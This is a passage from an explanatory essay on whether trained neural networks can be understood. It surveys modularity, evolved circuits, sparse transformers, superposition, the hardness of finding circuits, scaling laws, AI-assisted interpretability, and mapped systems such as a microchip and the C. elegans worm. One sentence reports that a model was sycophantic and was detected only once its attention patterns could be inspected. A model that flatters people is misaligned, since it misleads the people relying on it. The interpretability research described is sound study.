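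Designers also tend to divide a system into modules. Herbert Simon's "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962) explains why this helps. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts form groups that interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with each other. One example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Someone studying one room for an hour can therefore ignore the rest, and someone studying the building over a whole day can treat each room as having a single temperature.

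If any of 100 parts might affect any other, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible influences to check. If the parts form ten modules of ten, and modules affect one another only as wholes, the number falls to 990, with 900 inside modules and 90 between them. For 10,000 parts in 100 modules of 100, the number is a hundredth of what it would be without modules.

Design helps a little in explaining a trained transformer. Its architects gave attention heads and layers of neurons different jobs, but nothing below that level has a stated function, and the interfaces are wide. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the *residual stream*, a running total of the outputs of all earlier layers, as the channel through which layers communicate. In GPT-2 small it holds 768 numbers at each position, and a neuron in any layer can take input from all of them. The model's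 training is well documented, but labels such as "car detector" are findings that researchers add later, and they can be wrong.

The lack of a designer doesn't rule out modules. Simon thought that evolution favours them too, because complex systems arise much faster from stable subassemblies than from loose parts. Ordinary training gives less reason to expect them, since gradient descent adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling finished pieces. But nobody designed the brain either, so the objection shows only that a trained network lacks the advantages of a toaster or a microprocessor. The network still has an advantage over the brain, because researchers have full access to it.

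### Thompson's evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire and whose makers understood every component (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*). He used a corner of 100 cells, with 1,800 bits to set what each cell did and which neighbours it took inputs from. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. Many people thought this was impossible, because the circuit had no clock and each cell reacted in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the cycles it had to time.

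Thompson left the design to artificial evolution:

1. The computer generated 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each one onto the real chip and played it ten half-second tones.
3. It scored each circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones.
4. It kept the best circuit and bred 49 others, mostly from high scorers, changing an average of 2.7 bits in each.
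5. It repeated the process for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit used. He ruled out about half of them by tracing the wires back from the output. He then ran an ablation, fixing cells at constant values and keeping every change that did no harm, until only 32 working cells remained. Some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them badly disrupted the circuit, even though its own output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The same settings also worked less well on a different part of the same chip, so even a complete wiring diagram left out something that affected the circuit's behaviour.

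Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained part of the mechanism. Within about 200 billionths of a second after an input pulse ended, the circuit's response depended on how long the pulse had lasted, so something must have kept a trace of its length. They could not find that trace, and all their measurements indicated that the circuit was inactive during the pulse. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes Layzell and Jon Bird on a later set of evolved circuits, whose workings had "proved difficult to clarify" even when the designs broke no rules.

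These engineers were studying a circuit that nobody had designed, and they could see little of what happened inside it. Layzell (1998) complained in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that test equipment could reach only a small region of such chips. Only the lack of a design carries over to neural networks. Weights affect one another only through the arithmetic in the program, and a copy on another computer behaves the same apart from rounding, so a network can't contain a part that works through the power supply. Researchers can also record every number that an input produces. Thompson's case is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take to explain a network, but it shows that a grown system can be baffling even with only 32 working parts.

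### Explaining the recipe instead of the result

One reply is to explain the part that people did design. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the short, readable training program is also more useful to know than the unreadable weights, because someone who understands the program can change it to build other networks.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a trained network's weights have a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long tried to reduce Go to instruction books and have largely failed. They expect systems with broad abilities to be even harder to summarise than a Go program, because much of what such systems learn is arbitrary. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song has red ones, and nobody could derive these facts from a principle. The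 weights of a network that learns such facts may be just as irregular.

Lillicrap and Kording think the same is true of brains. They estimate that human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits of information, or about one bit for every 170,000 of the brain's roughly 10^15 synapses, so genes can't specify the connections one by one. They therefore advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns before asking how it works.

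If this is right, network researchers have a large head start. They know the exact learning rule of every network they train, because someone wrote it, while neuroscientists are still looking for the brain's. Their knowledge of the rule is the maker's knowledge that Vico described.

But people can understand every line of a training recipe without understanding why it produces its results. The code that trained GPT-3, for example, contains nothing about in-context learning. Knowing the recipe also doesn't explain why two networks trained from it differ. The PolyPythias models, which differed only in their random seeds, had similar scores but often answered individual questions differently. Someone who wants to know why one model made a particular mistake still has to look at its weights.

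### Evolution didn't aim at legibility either

Gurnee and colleagues defend the attempt to explain the weights. They concede that training doesn't favor readable networks, but point out that natural selection didn't favor readable cells either. Biologists have still made progress because cells work under tight constraints. Cells have limited energy and space, store their instructions in DNA and RNA, and use proteins for most of their functions, so similar solutions recur. Networks also have limits, such as the number and size of their weights and the kinds of algorithm their architecture can express, and the team expects these to produce recurring patterns too.

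A search of seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights found some neurons that seemed to have a single clear function. One responded to French text, and another responded to the word "return" only in programs written in Go. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model increased its loss on French text by 8 per cent and hardly affected other text. The largest model also had a French neuron, but setting it to zero increased the loss on French text by only 0.2 per cent.

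In the early layers, no single neuron represented "social security". The combined activity of three neurons identified the phrase almost perfectly, although each also responded to many unrelated phrases. All seven models came from one family and were trained on the same data, so the study can't show how widely these patterns occur. Induction heads are better evidence of a widespread pattern, since researchers have found them in many families of models.

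*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, presented in 2026) suggests that ordinary networks are also less tangled than many researchers had assumed. Researchers have usually trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-express a model's activity in cleaner units. Arora and colleagues found that a model's own neurons gave an equally sparse description.

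The comparison with biology supports the view that people can explain grown systems, but it is weaker evidence about how soon they will. Gurnee and colleagues expect that fully explaining networks will take "a comparable amount of effort as interpreting biological ones", though they also believe that experiments on networks are unusually fast, cheap and precise. These beliefs support the cautious claim that access helps, but not a forecast that explaining networks will take only a few years, since biologists have been working on their systems for a very long time.

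### Training networks to be easier to read

Biologists can't change how the animals they study evolved, but people can change how they train the next network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. This imposes something like Simon's narrow interfaces without specifying what any part should do.

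They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in the programming language Python, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still achieved a loss of 0.15 when they fixed every other part of the model at its average value. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. Averaged across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or *dense*, model that predicted text equally well.

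In one task the model must close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. This determines which mark the model predicts.

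The circuit has 12 nodes (such as neurons and the channels that link layers) and nine connections. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those nine, so an investigator might have been able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Gao and colleagues put another circuit to a harder test by using it to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, which they had not analyzed. Being able to predict a mistake from the circuit is intelligibility in the strict sense. But they had chosen the three circuits they interpreted by hand for their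 apparent simplicity, and each took about a researcher-day.

Some of the small circuits may be artefacts of the search. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this more than 95 per cent of the time, although the model had never learned the task. The real task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

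In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people were opposite sexes. When both were the same sex, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits he found nearly always failed. They had apparently chosen the pronoun that didn't match the second person, a shortcut the full model could not have relied on. Drori blames the search method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising.

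In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined weights one at a time instead of searching for circuits. They removed a weight, noted where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. To pass, a rule could apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least three-quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover no more than a quarter.

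| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights (dense) | General text | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, one sparse and one dense. The share of readable weights was about six times as large in the sparse model. Even in the best model, though, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. A rule also shows only when a weight matters, and a designer would know more about the weight than that.

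Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. To measure how readable the neurons were, they had a language model describe what activated each one and then use the description to guess whether new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87 per cent of the time for their sparse model and 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, where chance is 50 per cent. They also looked for circuits behind 15 individual predictions. In 14 cases 50 neurons or fewer were enough, and the median was 12. Limiting active neurons may also take less computation than limiting weights. They estimate that cutting the active neurons in each layer from 64 to 8 while keeping the same loss requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide. They tested this only in five-layer models trained on children's stories.

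Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, to train and to run, partly because graphics chips are built for dense matrices. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the first author, calls this a "terrible cost" that he accepts because weight sparsity makes the circuits so clean. He and his colleagues hope to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3 and look for the same circuits in dense models, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading ones.

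They have also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A test on a different task showed a weaker effect.

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues reported that researchers still struggle to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020, thousands of times as many, and some newer models have more than a trillion. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case a more efficient method of training readable networks would not be enough.

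## What size and complexity do to explanation

A model with a trillion weights is a million times larger than one with a million weights, but it may not be a million times harder to explain. People who call a network too big to understand usually count its parts. They could also count its different kinds of parts, or measure the length of the shortest adequate explanation, and these three measures can give very different answers.

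### Three ways to measure a system

A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how they come apart. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and it has six parts:

| Part | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

The network combines all six outputs by XOR. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ adds nothing. So although the network has six parts of four different kinds, the five words "it copies the second input" explain it.

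The most common reason that real networks have few distinct parts is *weight-tying*, in which many neurons share one set of weights. An image network that looks for vertical edges at every position in a 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 edge detectors, but anyone who understands one of them understands them all. Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* estimates that weight-tying often cuts the number of neurons to study in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. The image network InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons for early vision, even on a generous definition, while V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, has about 150 million neurons. At an hour per neuron, one person could study the first set in half a working year and the second in about 75,000 working years. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because many V1 cells do similar jobs for different parts of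 the visual field, though none are exact copies.

Weight-tying helps less with language models. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in the text, but the usual figure of hundreds of billions already includes each weight only once.

The length of the shortest explanation is the most important measure and the hardest to determine. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that the shortest explanation of a large network is hopelessly long. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table. A tester who sees 120 correct answers, without knowing where the table came from, learns only that those 120 are correct. Worden thinks the same is true of a large network, because any theory of it would be a list of billions of weights that could only be used by running the network. He considers this a permanent limit, even for a superintelligence.

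But a long table can have a short explanation. Suppose the table covers every pair of numbers up to 1,000, a million entries in all. Someone who can read it can compare every entry with the correct product in about a second. If they all match, the explanation is "it multiplies". If seven are wrong, the explanation is "it multiplies, except in these seven cases". The explanation is as long as the table only if the entries follow no pattern. Worden assumes that networks are like the table with no pattern, but that doesn't follow from the number of weights. He himself points out that a steam locomotive is complicated but has a simple and very useful property, which is that it stays on its rails.

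Worden has a stronger case about guarantees. A description that fits a network nearly everywhere may still have exceptions, and nobody can check every input to find them, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts.

### More features than neurons

Counting neurons can also make a network look simpler than it is. A *feature* is something about the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French. If every feature had its own neuron, a network could have no more features than neurons. Many researchers think networks exceed this limit through *superposition*, in which each feature is a pattern of activity across several neurons and the patterns overlap.

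Two neurons, for example, can represent three features if their outputs can be negative:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's output by the number in that feature's row and adds the results. If only A is present, the test for A gives 1, and the tests for B and C each give −0.5, which the layer can replace with zero. The tests become less accurate when features occur together. With A and B both present, the neurons output 0.5 and 0.87, and the tests for A and B each give about 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that are usually absent. A wide layer can also represent far more features this way, since the number of nearly independent patterns grows very quickly with the number of neurons.

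Neither neuron in the example has a clear meaning. The second is positive for B, negative for C and zero for A, and setting it to zero would leave the network unable to tell B from C. A researcher could record both neurons perfectly on every input and still not know which patterns to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find these patterns, but nobody knows how many features a large model has.

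### How much researchers have explained

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour, called *indirect object identification*, to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. The explanation is short, but it covers only one kind of sentence in a small model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) pointed out that researchers typically isolated such circuits by manual inspection.

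In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a partly automated method for much larger models. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, made of features instead of neurons, and ran it on a single prompt. They then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the answer. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas on the way to "Austin". The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They picked those prompts themselves, so that rate is not a reliable estimate for ordinary prompts. Each graph also covers only one answer.

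The figures from 2026 mostly describe far smaller models, such as the one in which 15 per cent of the nonzero weights had a reliable rule. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) reviewed the field in July in *Understanding Large Language Models* and judged its methods still far from explaining everything that language models do.

### Why finding a circuit can be hard

These low yields might come from immature methods or from the difficulty of the task itself. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the work needed to find circuits grows with the size of the network. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve every case in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that such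 algorithms can solve, and *NP* is the class for which they can check a proposed solution. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and an *NP-complete* problem is both NP-hard and in NP. Polynomial-time algorithms for these problems exist only if P equals NP, which most experts doubt.

Adolfi and colleagues proved many of their results by showing that a circuit problem contains another problem already known to be hard. One of these is finding a group of people who all know each other. Suppose there are six people with eight friendships among them, and we want three who are all friends. Build a network with:

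1. one input neuron, which activates a neuron for each person;
2. a neuron for each friendship, which becomes active only if both people's neurons are active;
3. one output neuron, which becomes active only if at least three friendship neurons are.

A circuit of eight neurons can give the same output as the whole network only if three people are all friends with one another. The circuit must include the input, the output and three friendship neurons, which leaves room for only three people. Checking every group of three is easy, but 1,000 people form about 3 × 10^41 groups of 20, which is too many to check. A fast method for finding small circuits in every network would also quickly find large groups of mutual friends, and nobody has such a method.

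The difficulty depends on what a researcher asks for:

| Request | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that works by itself | NP-complete | NP-hard, and probably harder |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few neurons that produce a chosen output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few neurons that include part of every working circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
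| A circuit of any size that works by itself, with one neuron known to be essential | Polynomial time | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

For the first four requests, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of fast approximation, such as an algorithm that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer. Shallow networks have the same problem. The proofs concern ordinary layers of neurons, which transformers also contain.

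### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

All the hardness results depend on unproved conjectures. The main results assume that P ≠ NP. Those about shallow networks assume that FPT ≠ W[1], a similar conjecture about whether a problem becomes tractable when some quantity, such as depth, stays small.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted another conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each, and held that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it as well. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

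$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

This running time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential, but much faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open and the main hardness results stand. The results about shallow networks also stand, but with less support. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one reason to believe the weaker conjecture but does not show that the conjecture is false. In *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, Molter (2026) has already used the weaker conjecture to recover some of the lower bounds that had rested on the hypothesis.

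The new algorithm won't make circuits easy to find in practice. Adolfi and colleagues showed that we can translate the NP-complete circuit problems into satisfiability problems like 3-SAT, but a translation can add many variables. Fortnow notes that these extra variables are why the algorithm brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Even without them, the saving is small at first. If we ignore the unknown constant in the formula and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is about 970,000 instead of a million.

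### Why real networks might be easier

NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm can handle *every* network, assuming P ≠ NP, but trained networks may be much easier to search than the worst cases. Satisfiability is NP-complete too, yet software for it works reasonably well on many practical problems. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that redundancy might help, because a search is more likely to find a circuit if many circuits do the same job. But the researcher then has to decide which of them is the explanation, the same difficulty that arose when tens of thousands of explanations fitted one tiny XOR network. Adolfi and colleagues also think that the evidence so far counts against real networks being easy to search, since existing methods often find circuits that don't match the model well or contain unnecessary parts.

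Researchers can also accept a circuit that may not be the smallest. A common method deletes parts one at a time and keeps each deletion that does no harm. It is quick, but on the six-part network that copies its second input, it removes only v₆. Deleting any of the other five changes the output. Without v₁ the network always outputs 0, and deleting one of v₂ to v₅ means the part it is paired with is no longer cancelled. The researcher would conclude that all five parts are essential, although v₁ is enough on its own. To discover this, they would have to delete v₂ and v₃ together, and v₄ and v₅ together. In language models, deletion can mislead in the opposite direction, when backup heads make an important part look unnecessary.

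Finding a circuit also does not prove that it works on new inputs. Hadad and colleagues used verification software to search for circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the full model's over a continuous range of images. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could fail after extremely small changes to the image. The guarantees are an advance, but so far they cover standard vision models, which are far smaller than leading language models.

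Neuroscience faces similar obstacles. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proved that one version of the search for a smallest neural circuit is PSPACE-hard, which is at least as hard as NP-hard, and that getting within a logarithmic factor of the smallest size is also PSPACE-hard. Hardness is therefore a reason to doubt that researchers will explain artificial networks quickly, but not a reason to think that brains will be easier.

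### Simple laws for complicated systems

Some explanations don't need circuits at all. Simon and colleagues model their proposed learning mechanics partly on the physics of gases, where having more molecules makes the laws more accurate. They consider it "all but hopeless" to follow every weight in a practical network, and instead give five lines of evidence that a coarser theory is possible:

- **Solvable cases.** Without the nonlinear rule in each neuron, a network becomes simple enough for people to calculate how it learns. It picks up the strongest patterns in the data first.
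- **Limits.** Networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer obey simpler equations, and real networks may be rough approximations of them.
- **Empirical laws.** A network's loss on new data falls predictably as its size, its data and the computation used to train it increase.
- **Training settings.** Doubling both the step size and the number of examples per step, while halving the number of steps, often leaves training almost unchanged.
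- **Universal behaviour.** Different networks trained on different tasks often develop in similar ways.

One of the empirical laws concerns *sharpness*, which measures how steeply the loss curves around the current weights, in the direction where it curves most. Take a single weight *w* with the loss ½λw², where λ is the sharpness. The gradient is λw, so a step of gradient descent with step size η gives

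$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\lambda w = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w$$

With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, each step multiplies *w* by −0.5, so the weight jumps from side to side but settles at zero. With λ = 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5 and the jumps keep growing. The boundary is λ = 2/η, which here is 20.

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that when they trained real networks on the whole dataset at every step, sharpness rose to about this boundary, 2/η, and then hovered there. On a perfect parabola, the weights would diverge once sharpness exceeded this value. In a real network, the growing jumps push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Theorists worked out a general account of this correction in 2022, and later work has predicted the path of the weights closely. The height of the plateau depends only on the step size, so people can predict it without knowing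 what any particular weight does. They still can't explain quantitatively why sharpness rises, except in simplified networks.

The laws that relate loss to scale are more famous and less well understood. In their simplest form, the loss is proportional to N^(−α), where N might be the amount of computation. If α were 0.1, ten times as much computation would cut the loss by about 21 per cent. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody knows why the loss follows such a law or what determines α, and that no theory can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. Researchers lack a theory rather than access, since they can measure these curves as often as their budgets allow.

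The successes show that a model with a huge number of weights can still have a short explanation, contrary to Worden's argument. But Simon and colleagues aim to predict averages, not to give guarantees about the worst case, such as whether some unusual prompt would make a model do something dangerous.

### Can AI do the work?

Even if the explanations are long, AI can help people find them. An experiment on a network is a computer program, so an AI agent can design it, run it and read the results without a laboratory. Language models already write the short descriptions of single neurons and weights that researchers use to measure how readable a network is.

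*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in October, tests whether agents can do more of the scientific work. It has 26 unsolved or partly solved problems from six sciences. Three are about language models with public weights, and all the others also run on a computer, including neuroscience tasks that use a simulated worm. An agent starts from a puzzling observation, runs experiments and proposes a mechanism. It has one graphics chip, four hours and up to 1,000 iterations for each problem.

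Geng and colleagues checked whether each proposed mechanism was consistent with basic facts of the field and how well it predicted new data. They also had two AI judges decide which of 306 scientific insights people could derive from the mechanisms.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insights supported | Problems where the mechanism broke a basic constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
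| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

In these results, the best two agents fall just short of scientists at prediction, although the abstract describes the agents as surpassing them. The gap in insight is much larger. The agents often found formulas that fitted the data without finding mechanisms that explained it, partly because, according to Geng and colleagues, they didn't run experiments that would reduce uncertainty.

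The comparison favours the humans because their scores reflect published research rather than four hours' work, and because some of the insight questions came from that research. The averages also cover all six sciences, so agents may do better or worse than average on language models. Still, cheap experiments alone were not enough for good explanations. An agent that cost about $24 per problem nearly matched scientists at prediction but fell far behind them at explanation.

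AI has had more striking success working directly on networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra read and edited raw weights. By changing 0.016 per cent of the weights in a small language model, it raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Other researchers have trained specialised models to read weights, and these can simulate small transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

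Ahmed tested how much a general-purpose model can understand about a network from its weights alone. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers as text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. The model did some impressive arithmetic, such as working out from stored statistics that one network had trained for only about three steps. But it mistook a satellite-image classifier that was 99.57 per cent accurate for one that recognised animals, and gave the name "frog" to an output linked to a feature that responded mostly to trees.

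CIFAR-10, a well-known image dataset, lists its ten kinds of vehicle and animal in a standard order. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a network trained on it, Claude correctly worked out which outputs belonged together but named them incorrectly because it followed the standard order. It seems to have relied on its memory of familiar datasets instead of tracing the computation.

These were mostly single runs, and Ahmed had deliberately removed the ability to experiment. Work by Takehi and colleagues suggests that this restriction matters a lot, because even an AI learns much less from reading every weight than from watching the network run. GPT-6 Astra could not tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could once it was able to inspect their attention patterns.

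AI has also made conceptual advances of the kind explanation needs. An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days of the announcements. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a circuit is the right explanation of a model's behaviour. An AI could therefore produce thousands of plausible explanations faster than people could find the good ones.

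Automation also can't shorten the shortest adequate explanation of a network. If the network resembles the multiplication table with seven mistakes, an AI might find the rule and the exceptions in an afternoon, and people could learn them in a minute. If the shortest explanation is a million pages long, an AI might still find it and use it to predict or repair the network, but no person could understand it.

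## Fully mapped systems that were still hard to understand

Researchers have made detailed maps of an old computer chip, the nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly, and a bacterium with an artificial genome. All four remained puzzling in some way, which suggests that mapping a system isn't enough to understand it well. But the maps left out very different amounts, so the cases differ in how strongly they support that conclusion.

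### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502 chip as a stand-in for a laboratory animal, and could follow all 3,510 of its transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours". They wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead them to the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then moves or adds numbers accordingly.

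In one experiment, the researchers forced each transistor to stay on, one at a time, then started each game and checked whether the first picture appeared.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.) The instructions for each game are on its cartridge, and the chip's transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use. A transistor is therefore not specific to Donkey Kong, even if disabling it stops only that game.

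Suppose a transistor helps the chip's adder carry a one into the eights column of a binary sum. Without it, the chip can still add 2 and 1, but not 7 and 1. If Donkey Kong happens to add 7 and 1 while starting up, and the other two games never need that carry, only Donkey Kong fails. A fourth game that adds 5 and 3 would fail too. The experiment correctly shows that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" suggests a purpose it doesn't have. Lazebnik's imagined biologists run the same risk when they shoot identical radios with metal particles and match the damaged parts to the faults.

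The other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread.

| Method | What it suggested | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Recording single transistors | Some respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
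| Averaging activity over small regions | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results) doesn't affect the registers (which hold other numbers) | It does affect them |
| Splitting all the activity into six components | Some components follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | This is correct, but explains little about how the chip processes information |

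The study is weaker evidence against full access than it may seem, for reasons that the researchers mostly concede. They had full access to the chip but deliberately limited how they used it. Because neuroscientists can rarely make an animal perform one isolated computation, Jonas and Kording probed the chip only while it ran whole games. A programmer could have made it repeat the same addition endlessly, and they would have learned much more about the adder by breaking transistors during that program. Their methods also searched for patterns without any hypothesis about what the chip might be computing. They say they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

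Engineers who have the right concepts do understand the chip: they can name each module, point to it on the silicon and say how its output depends on its inputs. The chip is also an unusually favourable case, because a small team designed it. Jonas and Kording urge caution about generalising to brains, which may differ in ways that suit the methods better, but they see little reason to expect better results there. Interpretability researchers can avoid at least one of the study's restrictions because they choose their own prompts. The random tokens that revealed induction heads isolated copying, much as a program that only did additions would isolate the adder.

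### What the worm's wiring diagram left out

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the usual example of a nervous system that people have mapped but don't understand. Sydney Brenner and his colleagues cut preserved worms into very thin slices, photographed them through an electron microscope and traced all 302 neurons from slice to slice. They published a nearly complete wiring diagram in 1986. The diagram had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. A later version that researchers still use has 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 *gap junctions*, which are direct electrical links between cells.

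The *C. elegans* wiring diagram shows which neurons touch and how many synapses they share. It doesn't show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, September 2026) says that the electrical recordings needed to confirm which neurons excite and which inhibit were still lacking. Modellers commonly assume that 26 of the neurons are inhibitory and the rest are excitatory.

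Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the signals directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron with a laser and recorded how the others in the head reacted. They combined results from 113 worms to cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of all the pairs in the head. Using a strict statistical test, they found a reliable response in 1,310 of these pairs, about 6 per cent.

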